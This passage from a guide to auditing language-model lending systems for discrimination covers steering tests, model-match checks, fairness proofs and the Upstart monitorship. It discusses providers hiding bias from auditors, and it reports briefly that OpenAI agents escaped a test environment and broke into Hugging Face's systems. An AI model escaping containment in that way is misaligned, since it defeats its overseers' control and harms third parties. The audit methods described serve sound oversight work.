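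The same problem affects their placebo test, which used mean differences between names from the same racial group. These were much shorter than the differences between groups, and steering with them reversed far fewer approvals. So names from different groups produce a larger internal difference than names from one group. But multiplying a shorter difference by the same k steers the model less strongly, so the test doesn't show how many approvals a placebo of equal length would have reversed.

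Two other models also gave equal approvals and had internal differences that grew across layers, but they responded differently to steering, so an auditor can't assume that the pattern in one model holds for another. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best on applications with Black names, and in later layers. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it produced no reliable reversals. At the layers where steering had an effect on Llama, the two permitted answers together received less than half of the model's probability, which suggests that steering had made its output incoherent.

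Tripathy and Buckmann used sparse autoencoders to look for a recognisable race feature in four layers of the Gemma model. They ranked features by how much their activation differed between Black and White names and found that none of the top ones had a racial meaning. Information about race may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small. As in any test based on names, part of the difference may reflect social class.

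### How strong steering can mislead

At layer 24, swapping a name moves the activations along the steering direction by about 1% of their size on average. The steering test pushes them 40 times as far, or about 40% of their size. It therefore shows what the model would do if the signal were far stronger than it is in the applications.

Pushing a model's activations to test their effect can create the effect the test seems to reveal. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often move activations outside their normal range. They showed the danger with a tiny network that takes in four numbers and answers "yes" if any of three internal units becomes active. The third unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the other two, and is active only if the result is positive.

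| Input | Numbers | Third unit's sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal "yes", type 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Normal "yes", type 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Normal "no", type 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −1 | No |
| Normal "no", type 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −2 | No |
| "No", type 1, plus the mean difference | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

The mean difference between the "yes" and "no" inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first "no" input changes the answer, but only through the third unit, which no normal input activates. A researcher who saw only the changed answer would wrongly think the intervention had shown how the network normally decides.

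The evidence for steering at modest strengths is stronger. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four open models towards or away from seven behaviours, such as refusing requests, with multipliers of at most 2. The chosen directions had a clear effect on held-out questions, while random directions of equal length had almost none. But the settings Raj chose to limit damage on three general tests still lowered accuracy on school maths problems by about 10 points on average.

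Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) used a stricter comparison in *SteerCheck*, adjusting every direction until it disturbed the model's answers to unrelated prompts by the same amount. When they steered a Qwen model away from agreeing with users' mistakes, random directions had on average 26.5% of the effect of the intended one. Directions that only loosely resembled it (a cosine similarity of about 0.3) had 73%. Part of a steering effect can therefore come from disturbing the model in general, and auditors have to measure how large that part is on the model they are auditing.

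A changed decision also doesn't establish what the direction represents. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found many different directions with indistinguishable effects on behaviour. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions that detect a concept well but suppress it when a researcher adds them. So steering along an accurate probe's direction may not have the expected effect.

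At the example lender, a steering test that takes account of these problems could go as follows:

1. Choose the layer on one set of applications and run the test on another.
2. Start at k = 1 and increase the strength gradually. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that researchers currently choose it ad hoc.
3. Repeat each test with random directions and with differences between names from the same group, adjusted to cause equal disturbance on unrelated text.
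4. Push in the opposite direction as well.
5. Check that the model still gives valid answers and still rates applicants with good finances above those with bad ones.
6. Report how far the steered activations lie outside the range for real applications.

### Removing the signal instead of strengthening it

If a paired test has found a gap, an auditor can try to remove the internal signal and see whether the gap shrinks. This gives more direct evidence about the system's actual decisions than a test that exaggerates the signal.

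Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tried this with simulated university admissions. A small Gemma model admitted 62% of applicants with White names and 49.75% of those with Black names. The researchers searched for the part of the activations that carried race by swapping it between applicants:

h′ = h_target − P·h_target + P·h_source,

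where P picks out the candidate part, h_target belongs to the applicant under consideration and h_source to another. If P has found the right part, the swap should have the same effect on the decision as changing the applicant's name. At the best layer, it did so in up to 85% of tests.

They then replaced that part with its average over all groups. Their measure of inequality fell by 57%, although Black applicants now had an advantage of about 5 points over White applicants. Removing a random part of the same size made the model reject everyone, which gives a perfect equality score. An auditor must therefore check the overall approval rate as well as the gap between groups.

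The result did not hold in a new format. When Nguyen and Tan presented the same kind of profile as a bulleted list, averaging out the part they had found earlier cut the admission rate from about 41% to 4%. The auditor of a lending model should locate the signal using the lender's own template, and locate it again if the template changes.

Cook and Kazinnik had more consistent success with models that treated Black and White loan applicants differently. They added a vector that counteracted the racial signal, which reduced the gaps in loan terms by 33% on average and by up to 70%.

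The example lender's paired test found 40 decisions that favoured group A and 18 that favoured group B. Suppose that averaging out the signal left 13 decisions favouring one group and 12 favouring the other, while the approval rate stayed near 27%. If removing random parts of the same size left the original imbalance, the auditor would have good evidence that this signal contributed to the unequal treatment.

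### Whether tests of outputs are enough

Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing outputs is not enough and propose also testing internal representations. Their best argument is that equal decisions can be fragile. They had another language model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names. In four searches, the best instructions produced gaps of 27.6, 21.6, 7.8 and 1.8 percentage points on new applications. None of these instructions mentioned race, though two directed the model's attention to applicants' names. They also found that training fewer than 6,000 of the model's 12 billion weights was enough to create a large gap.

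Changes made with better intentions can have similar effects. When Nguyen and Tan told their Gemma model not to discriminate in hiring, their measure of inequality more than doubled. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared base models with versions that developers had trained to follow instructions. The weight on being Black, which counted in an applicant's favour, was about five times as large in the trained versions (0.094 against 0.019). The weights on education and experience also grew, by about sixfold, so the trained versions were more responsive to almost everything about an applicant.

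These findings are weaker evidence that the original model was biased. A model that can read names can presumably be trained to refuse applicants with almost any set of names, whatever associations it had before. Instructions to judge people by their names would be a problem even if the model were unbiased. To check whether a later version discriminates, the lender can rerun the paired test on it, which takes less work than steering and measures the decisions themselves.

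A model can produce equal results on one output test and still discriminate in ways the test did not cover. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) changed the neighbourhood in real US mortgage applications instead of the name. Three of four open models denied applications from mostly minority areas more often than financially identical ones from White areas, by up to 20.6 points. The study found this from outputs alone, so auditors may only need a broader output test to find what a narrow one misses.

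Internal signals matter more in a hybrid system, where the scorecard uses the language model's activations instead of its answers. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found models that internally associated florists and nurses with women but answered "male" when they had to guess from an unclear image. A scorecard built on such activations could pick up an association that doesn't appear in the model's answers. The auditor should probe the numbers that go into the scorecard, then run the paired test on the scorecard's decisions.

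Models that make equal decisions across groups sometimes show no internal difference either. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant gaps by race or sex in hiring decisions or in an internal measure of how expert the models rated each candidate.

### Whether a latent signal is discrimination

An internal signal of race or sex is not discrimination in itself, because a signal that changes no decision treats nobody differently and burdens no group. US enforcement has also looked at conduct. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) notes that fair-housing cases against agents who direct buyers to different areas have historically relied on investigators comparing how paired testers were treated.

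An internal signal of race or sex that a small change to the prompt can activate can still be relevant to a lender's other duties. Under the EU AI Act's coming duty to look for bias, such a signal is a reason to test further. In the United States, a lender that knew of the signal and then chose a prompt that activated it would find it harder to argue that the resulting gap was accidental.

### What the auditor may write

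Suppose a paired test at another lender finds no gap, but the model's activations differ by group, and decisions change when the auditor makes that difference 20 times larger. The auditor can report that names had no detectable effect on the decisions tested, and state the smallest gap the test could have found. The report can add that the model represents information associated with the names, and that this information affected decisions only at 20 times its normal strength. It can also recommend that the lender repeat the paired test after any change to the prompt, adapter or base model. On this evidence, the report should not call the system biased or certify that it is free of bias.

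Other results justify different statements.

| Result | What the auditor may write | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts the group accurately | The activations contain information about the group | That decisions depend on it |
| A probe does no better than chance on a small sample | The test was too weak to settle the question | That the information is absent |
| Steering near k = 1 changes decisions, and equally disruptive controls do not | The signal can probably affect borderline cases, which need more paired tests | The size of any gap among real applicants |
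| Removing the signal narrows a gap found with paired applications, and random controls do not | The signal contributes to unequal treatment | That the lender intended it, or that no other signal contributes |

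## Checking that the audited model is the one in use

An audit result applies only to the system the auditor tested. Lenders rarely want experiments on a live system, so auditors often work on a copy, which can differ from the system that handles real applications. Even if both use the same model file, a different setting elsewhere in the system can change who gets a loan.

### What has to match

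| Component | How a difference can change the approval gap |
|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | The adapter stores only changes to the original weights, so the same adapter file gives different scores on another release of the base model |
| Adapter | The same base file gives different scores with another adapter, or with another value of the scaling constant α |
| Numerical precision | Rounding the weights shifts the scores slightly, which can change decisions near the cut-off |
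| Prompt or input format | A new template may include a name or address that the old one left out |
| Cut-off | At the example lender, lowering it from 20% to 15% would widen the gap from 8 to 11 points |
| Later rules | Refusing everyone with less than six months in their job affects one group more if its members change jobs more often |
| Human overrides | Reviewers may rescue borderline applicants from one group more often |

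A difference in numerical precision between the audited model and the one in use is easy to overlook. A lender can quantise a model, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of the usual 16, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on four open models with 8 or 14 billion weights in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*. When the models predicted incomes from 200 descriptions of people, one model's gap between men and women was 6.1 points before quantisation and either 13.8 or 0.4 points afterwards, depending on the method. The exact sizes are uncertain, because about eight changed answers could produce the larger figure if the descriptions were split evenly between the sexes.

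Checking accuracy would not reveal such a change. One 4-bit quantisation method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 63.1% to 64.8%, but also raised its score for stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions from 3.8 to 7.0. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) also warns that quantisation can amplify or suppress bias in unexpected ways.

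### Fingerprints and replayed decisions

At the example lender, the auditor could check the match as follows:

1. Compute a cryptographic hash of every file in the audited copy and on the live servers, including the base weights, adapter, tokenizer, text template and settings. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single character produces a completely different code.
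2. Get the full log of decisions for the period, with the exact input text, the default probability, the model's decision and the final decision.
3. Draw a random sample only after the lender has handed over the log, so that nobody at the lender can choose the cases.
4. Run the sampled inputs through the audited copy and compare the results with the log.
5. Find the cause of every mismatch.

Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but not which file the server used when it scored an application. Harmless steps, such as merging the adapter into the base model, also change the hash. Replaying decisions tests what the server did. Different chips can give slightly different results for the same model, so the auditor should set a tolerance in advance, such as 0.1 percentage points of default probability, and count any larger difference as a mismatch.

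Suppose the auditor replays 300 decisions and finds no mismatch. If the true mismatch rate were p, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰,

which is about 5% when p is 1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. A quick approximation for a sample of n without mismatches is 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 replays. With one mismatch in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

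A mismatch rate of 1% can change the gap by more than 1 point. If group B makes up a fifth of applicants and all the mismatches are in that group, they affect 5% of its decisions and could move the 8-point gap by up to 5 points. The auditor can guard against this by replaying 300 decisions from each group. If all 600 match, the auditor can conclude with the same confidence that the two groups' mismatch rates add up to less than about 1%, so mismatches can change the gap by at most about 1 point.

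The replay covers only the automated steps. For borderline cases, the auditor should compare the model's output with the log and then count how often reviewers overruled the model in each group. The replay also misses decisions that the lender left out of the log, so the auditor can ask some applicants for their decision letters and check that each decision is in the log.

### When to repeat the audit

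The lender and auditor should agree in advance which changes require a new test. A new adapter or base model requires new paired applications and a new measurement of the approval gap, because earlier results may no longer apply. A new prompt or template also requires new paired applications. After a change to the cut-off, the auditor can recalculate approval rates from stored scores without querying the model. After a change of precision or hardware, a replay shows whether decisions have changed, and the auditor needs to test further only if they have.

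The gap can also change while the whole system stays the same. In the earlier example of two districts, the model approves 64% of applicants from district 1 and 44% from district 2, and 60% of group B live in district 2. If an advertising campaign raised that share to 80%, group B's approval rate would fall from 52% to 48% and the gap would grow from 8 to 12 points. The lender should therefore track where applicants live, what they earn and what they owe, and call the auditor back if any of these shifts by more than an agreed amount.

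The auditor should write new test files each time, because a lender that kept the old ones could adjust its next adapter until the adapter passed.

### Checking answers against outside evidence

A provider could give an auditor different answers from those it gives customers. This is a separate problem from a model recognising a test by itself. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses this problem, among others, to measure the value of deeper access. Several defences need less access, or no access to the weights.

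An auditor who knows the right answers for some cases can check whether the provider's answers are plausible. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes flagging a provider whose answers disagree with the auditor's labelled data more often than a good model's would. The paper proves that a provider who knows what the auditor expects can always produce answers that look both fair and honest, so the auditor must keep the data private.

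Tests of the method used two conventional models that predict employment from census data and a small network that classifies photographs. Providers could conceal gaps of 10 to 20 points. As the auditor's sample grew to 5,000 cases, the gap a provider could hide fell to zero in only one of four settings, recognising smiles. That task is easy, so models make few errors and altered answers stand out.

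Loan defaults are much harder to predict, so the example lender's auditor would have to tolerate many disagreements. The auditor would also need repayment outcomes, which refused applicants do not have. If the auditor's data show no gap between groups, the method cannot detect answers altered to look equal, because they fit the data well. Collecting the data is the main burden. The researchers did not test a language model.

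Records of what customers were told make a better comparison, because they come from the live system. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) shows that auditors who see only the provider's audit interface cannot detect altered answers that meet the fairness threshold, however many queries they send. The paper therefore compares the interface's answers with an independent source.

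The two sources don't have to match perfectly. In a test on income data, the method for matching them was 94.2% accurate, so about 7 of 127 comparisons would disagree even if the provider were honest. With those 127 comparisons, out of 750 queries, the auditor had a 70% chance of detecting altered answers. The auditor has to estimate the matching error independently, because a provider that supplied the figure could blame altered answers on poor matching.

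At the example lender, recent applicants could donate their applications and the decisions they received. The auditor could then submit the same applications through the test channel and compare the decisions. This works for a model of any size, but the auditor has to find enough willing applicants.

### Hiding which queries belong to the audit

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, August 2026) describes a way to prevent the provider from learning which answers the auditor will use. The auditor and provider agree on a large pool of applications, and the provider records an answer for every one and commits to the full set. The auditor then fetches a random sample of the answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic way to read a database entry without revealing which one.

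The sample includes k applications for which the auditor already knows the answer a customer would get. If the provider altered m of the N answers in the pool, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − q · m/N)ᵏ,

where q is the probability that the provider fails to recognise one of these check cases.

In a model that predicts credit-card defaults, the gap between the sexes was 2.8 points. Godinot and colleagues calculate that if the provider tried to hide half of this gap, 50 check cases would expose the attempt 20.2% of the time in an ordinary audit and 36.4% of the time with hidden queries. Small groups remain hard to protect. In a test on social media posts, where the smaller group made up 8% of the pool and the gap was only 0.8 points, the detection rate with hidden queries was 2.8%.

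The credit-card result probably overstates the benefit, because it assumes that the provider removes the whole gap from the pool to reduce its risk of failing on an unknown sample. If the provider removed only half the gap, it would alter about the same share of answers as in an ordinary audit, so the auditor would catch it about as rarely. However, it would fail the fairness test about half the time.

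Fetching one answer from a 128-megabyte database took about 28 milliseconds. Answering the whole pool, which was twice the size of the audit sample in these tests, takes more work. The provider also has to cooperate, so the method suits a regulator better than an independent auditor. The method doesn't depend on the type of model, but the researchers used decision trees, and nobody has yet shown it on a fine-tuned language model.

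### Pooling evidence among auditors

Auditors who each have only a few realistic applications can combine their results. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method in which auditors query a model in rounds and share only four counts: the number of queries from each group and the number of favourable answers in each. Adding up the counts gives the same gap between the groups that one auditor with all the queries would find.

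An auditor who secretly works for the provider could report invented counts. Each honest auditor therefore compares everyone's new counts with their own earlier ones, and gives them the weight

w = 1 / (1 + S)²,

where S is the largest deviation from the expected counts, in standard deviations, up to a limit of 8. Counts that are 3 standard deviations off get a sixteenth of the normal weight. Comparing auditors with their own past results, and not with each other, avoids penalising an honest auditor who serves an unusual population.

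The researchers tested two general language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Lenders might fine-tune models of this size, but the researchers did not fine-tune these. In one test, 20 honest auditors worked alongside 1 to 19 dishonest ones. The audits wrongly passed an unfair model 97% of the time without the weighting and 3% of the time with it. All the experiments took about 100 hours of computing on graphics processors.

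This method protects against dishonest auditors and assumes that the provider treats audit queries like any others. If the provider answers audit queries differently, the method helps only if queries from many organisations are harder to distinguish from ordinary traffic. Auditors of a lender would also need a way to submit applications without failing its identity checks.

### Cryptographic proofs of fairness

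A zero-knowledge proof lets a lender convince an auditor that a statement about its model is true without revealing the weights. The lender first publishes a commitment, a code tied to those exact weights that keeps them secret. If the lender later changes the model, proofs for the new weights will not match the old commitment.

Researchers have used such proofs to support different claims. *FairProof* (2024) gives a customer a certificate of how fairly the model treats cases like theirs, and proves that the same committed model serves everyone. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) proves that the gap in the answers customers received is below a limit, so the proof also covers a provider that switches models after the audit. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on the gap from the model's weights and population statistics, such as the groups' average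 incomes. This avoids running the model on applications, but the limit holds only if the statistics fit the lender's applicants.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) extended the approach to large language models. The auditor first chooses the measure, and the lender then commits to its model's weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, so the lender cannot tune the model to the test.

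| Method | Largest model timed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *FairProof* | 130 weights | 236 seconds per customer query |
| Franzese and colleagues | 42.5 million weights | 0.23 seconds per customer query, plus an average of 9.7 seconds in the later audit |
| Zhang and colleagues | 47 million weights | 343 seconds for the whole proof |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for a text of 512 tokens |

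Only Liang and colleagues' method has been timed at the size of a large language model. They timed the main operations separately on artificial inputs and added up the times, but did not run a complete fairness audit. If the time grew in proportion to the number of texts, proving the results of 1,500 paired applications on the largest model would take about four and a half days on one graphics processor. The auditor would need less than half a second to check each proof.

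The suggested fairness measure is the difference in average prediction error between two groups, so an auditor studying approvals would have to add the approval cut-off to it. The proof also uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers. Rounding can change the gap between groups, so the auditor would have to replay decisions through that copy too. A proof about the committed weights does not show that customers' answers came from them, so the auditor would also need a check on the live system, like the one in *OATH*. No proof about the weights covers what human reviewers do with borderline applications.

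## Trade secrets, privacy and security: how access can be arranged

A cryptographic proof can settle a narrow question without revealing the model. Most other methods require records, training data or weights, which lenders have reasons to withhold. Many of those reasons concern the risk of the material leaving the lender's control, but an auditor can often use it without taking it away.

### Trade secrets

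A competitor could learn from a lender's model which borrowers it considers safe, and applicants could learn how to word an application. At the example lender, the base model is public, so the secrets are the adapter, the loan data, the text template and the cut-off. An audit report rarely needs to disclose any of these. It can give an approval gap with its margin of error, which reveals almost nothing about how the model works. A contract can stop the auditor from sharing what the report leaves out or working for a competitor.

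Companies have also argued that auditors do not need to look inside a system. Casper and colleagues cite Google's claim, made while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act in 2021, that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. The claim is reasonable for tests that use paired applications, but not for a search for less discriminatory alternatives, which requires retraining the model.

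In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice limited the use of trade secrets to refuse explanations. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes the case. An Austrian woman could not get a mobile phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had given the phone company a negative score for her. The score she later obtained showed very good credit standing, but the agency cited trade secrecy when she asked how it had produced the negative score.

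The court held that the agency had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had used to turn her data into that result. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people would not understand it. This right still applies when trade secrets are involved. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

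Bauer and colleagues think the right could in principle extend to a model's learned parameters, if these helped the applicant understand the result. A language model's weights seem unlikely to help, since they are even less intelligible than a formula. The court's procedure is more useful as a precedent for audits, because it lets a neutral body examine a secret without publishing it. Bauer and colleagues propose a permanent intermediary between scoring companies and consumers, which would write reports explaining scores. The right belongs to the person who was scored, so an auditor cannot use it to demand a model.

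### Applicants' data and theft of the model

Loan applications contain incomes, debts and sometimes accounts of illness or divorce, which the lender has a legal duty to protect. Synthetic records can hide a gap between groups, and removing names can change the model's answers, so it is usually better for the auditor to analyze the real records on the lender's computers. A member of staff checks that the auditor takes away only totals, and none for very small groups. In the EU, the lender's staff may have to run the auditor's code on data about ethnic origin themselves.

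Weights can also contain personal data, because a model may memorise phrases from the applications used to fine-tune it. The European Data Protection Board concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A lender that hands over an adapter may therefore be sharing applicants' data as well as a trade secret.

A lender could not get the adapter back if someone leaked it. An adapter the size of *FinVector-Market-4B*'s takes up about 42 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, so anyone with the file can copy it in seconds. Limiting the auditor to queries reduces this risk but does not remove it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* points out that people can use query access to infer a model's characteristics, extract training data or train an imitation. A lender can respond by logging and capping queries.

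An auditor who needs deeper access can send code to a server that holds the model and receive only the results, such as the average difference in activations between two groups. The lender can limit how much data leaves the server. At a limit of one megabyte a day, stealing a 42-megabyte adapter would take six weeks.

If any material leaves the lender, the auditor's own security matters. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had an outside firm examine the security controls of its testing platform for the *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). SOC 2 is a framework from the US accounting profession. A Type 1 examination covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 examination also tests whether they worked over a period of months. A lender could reasonably ask for a Type 2 examination before it releases weights.

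### Supplier contracts, cost and legal risk

Anyone can download the example lender's base model, so the lender can share its adapter without breaking a promise to the supplier. A lender that licensed a closed model may have agreed to keep the weights secret, and a lender that fine-tuned a model through its developer's service never had the weights. In either case, the lender can share its loan records and text template, and the supplier can run the auditor's analysis on its own servers.

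Lenders can most easily secure a right to audit before they sign with a supplier. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require the provider of a credit-scoring system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A lender could cite this duty when it negotiates, although the duty does not give outside auditors a right of access.

Cost is a serious objection for small lenders. Under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), the US lending platform Upstart agreed to pay up to $1.75 million for an audit lasting more than two years. The fee covered a search for alternative models by lawyers, statisticians and machine-learning specialists. Sending 1,500 paired applications through a test channel would cost far less, so a small lender's audit could start there and go further only if the test found a problem.

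Lawyers may also advise against an audit because its results could help someone sue. A lender can hire the auditor through its law firm and try to keep the findings privileged, but if this works, it also keeps them from the public. Another option is to ask likely plaintiffs to promise not to sue during the audit. Not testing also carries a risk, as Earnest's settlement with Massachusetts showed.

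### Auditors without an invitation

An academic or journalist who tests a lender without permission may break its website's terms of service, which often forbid submitting false information or running automated queries. The auditor could then lose the account or face a claim for breach of contract.

Researchers have also feared prosecution under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In 2020 a federal court concluded in *Sandvig v. Barr* that researchers who planned to create fictitious profiles on job sites to test for discrimination would not commit a crime under the act by breaking the sites' terms of service. A year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court also read the act narrowly. It held that people exceed authorised access if they enter parts of a computer that are off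 limits to them, but not if they use access they already have for an improper purpose.

Fictitious loan applications are riskier than fictitious job profiles because knowingly making a false statement to influence a federally insured bank's loan decision is a separate federal crime. An auditor who tests a lender uninvited is safer working with volunteers who apply truthfully or donate their records.

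*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosure, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because a company can end a study by closing an account, without going to court. A lender could make both promises, but it could not waive the criminal law on false applications, so legislators would have to create an exception.

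EU law already obliges very large online platforms to give approved researchers data for certain studies. It does not cover lenders.

### Test channels, secure rooms and court-ordered reviews

The simplest arrangement is a restricted interface, such as a test channel with a query quota, which lets the lender keep all its files. For a deeper examination, the auditor can work at the lender's offices or in a remote computing environment that the lender controls. How much the auditor learns still depends on the terms of access. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information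 from their report. They could not query the main model involved, so they had less than black-box access to it.

A court can strengthen an auditor's position. In 2022 the US Department of Justice settled a lawsuit alleging that Meta's advertising system discriminated in choosing who saw housing advertisements. The parties chose the consulting firm Guidehouse to check whether Meta kept to agreed limits, and the court could resolve disputes over what Meta had to disclose.

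### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart and two of its critics reached a similar arrangement without a lawsuit. Upstart's model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early, and its partner banks lend based on those predictions. In February 2020 the non-profit Student Borrower Protection Center reported that Upstart's use of education data led to higher charges for people who had attended Black or Hispanic colleges. Upstart disputed this, but it stopped grouping colleges by their students' entrance-exam scores and used graduates' incomes instead, adjusted so that minority-serving colleges were on average equal to others.

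In December 2020 Upstart agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm worked with the machine-learning company Sentrana and with Bernard Siskin of BLDS, which is one of the firms now suing over the CFPB's 2026 rule.

Upstart paid for the work but could not dismiss the monitor without good cause, and the fee did not depend on the findings. The monitor chose the tests after consulting all three parties. Upstart could withhold source code and details of its algorithms unless the monitor decided it needed them. The company agreed to adopt the monitor's recommendations.

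In return, the two organisations promised not to sue Upstart under ECOA or the Fair Housing Act during the agreement. If Upstart refused a recommendation, they could end the agreement and sue.

The monitor had the final say on its reports, after each party had two weeks to comment and everyone had spent up to 30 days trying to resolve disagreements. But the public versions could not include Upstart's specific results on any test. The parties also had to try to keep out any suggestion that Upstart was legally liable.

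Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes the monitor's access. Upstart supplied applicants' data, a list of the model's inputs and its own BISG estimates of race. For some tests, it replaced the input names with generic labels. The monitor built a copy of the model to try out alternatives. It then planned to retrain promising ones inside Upstart's systems and run the results through Upstart's pricing and approval software.

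In the final report, Relman Colfax (2024) called these safeguards cumbersome and explained that testing took much more time and labour than it would have taken the company itself or a regulator working in confidence.

The monitor found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of White applicants' rate, its threshold for further investigation. The public reports do not give the exact ratio. The true gap may have been larger, because the monitor weighted applicants by BISG probabilities, a method that generally understates gaps. Differences in interest rates stayed below the monitor's threshold.

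The monitor also looked for proxies by training models to predict applicants' race and national origin from Upstart's inputs. The better of the two models that used all the inputs scored 0.495 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.434 for random guesses that matched each group's share of borrowers. That is weak evidence of proxies, but errors in the estimated race labels would also have lowered the score. Relman Colfax adds that inputs might combine inside Upstart's model to form a proxy, which this test could not detect.

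Next, the monitor searched for less discriminatory alternatives to Upstart's model by removing inputs and changing training settings, then compared two candidates with the existing model (Relman Colfax, 2022).

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error, in points | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher; size not public | At least 0.90 |
| Change in number of loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
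| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit figures assume that the existing model predicts every borrower's behaviour correctly, so they favour that model. Upstart would have earned fees from the extra loans under either alternative, but its partners would have borne any losses and might have taken their money elsewhere. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at predicting default alone.

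Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative model could lose. Upstart measured a model's error on several subsets of its loans and took the average. The monitor calculated that this average had a standard error of 10 points, and would recommend any fairer model whose average error was within 10 points of the existing one. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not. Upstart instead compared the two models on each subset and tested whether the difference between them was statistically significant.

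The methods can lead to different decisions. Suppose the existing model's errors on five subsets are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 points, and an alternative is 5 points worse on each. The standard error of the existing model's average is about 7 points, so the monitor would accept the alternative. Upstart would reject it because it did worse on all five subsets.

Upstart's method is better for testing whether an alternative is less accurate, but the law may tolerate a loss that is too small to matter. The monitor's method is an awkward way to set that limit, because the standard error, and with it the tolerated loss, shrinks as the company uses more subsets. Relman Colfax estimated a tolerance of about 5 points with 15 subsets, instead of 10 points with five. With enough data, the monitor would also accept almost no loss.

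The monitor had some direct evidence that small losses in accuracy might not matter. It trained simplified versions of the existing model and a fairer alternative on older loans. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the existing model's on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, and it did better than the existing model on two of five subsets of those later loans. However, the monitor had chosen the alternative's inputs using data that included the later loans, so the test may have overstated the alternative's performance.

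Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor could not recommend Model 2 and instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future models. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations, including a search for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio fell below 0.90, but it rejected the standard for acceptable accuracy. It offered its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce approval disparities, but the monitor did not verify this.

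The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement. Relman Colfax accepted that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that if a company insists that a fairer model be as accurate as its existing one, it will rarely if ever adopt one, no matter how elaborate its tests are.

A future agreement could avoid part of this trouble by setting the acceptable loss of accuracy before anyone sees the results. It could also require the company to keep a working copy of the audited model and to announce changes. The monitor's agreement did not require notice of changes, although the CFPB had already obtained advance notice of significant changes to Upstart's model, along with documentation and test results, under a separate arrangement in 2020.

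Such an agreement would probably be harder to obtain now that Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact, because a lender of unsecured loans has less to gain from a promise not to sue.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two AI developers have recently given outside evaluators longer-term access, though to study the general safety of their models, not discrimination in lending. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff members had access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

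OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed, so it matters what counts as confidential and how long a delay can last. If a lender could postpone an audit report for six months, its model might go on unfairly refusing people loans in the meantime.

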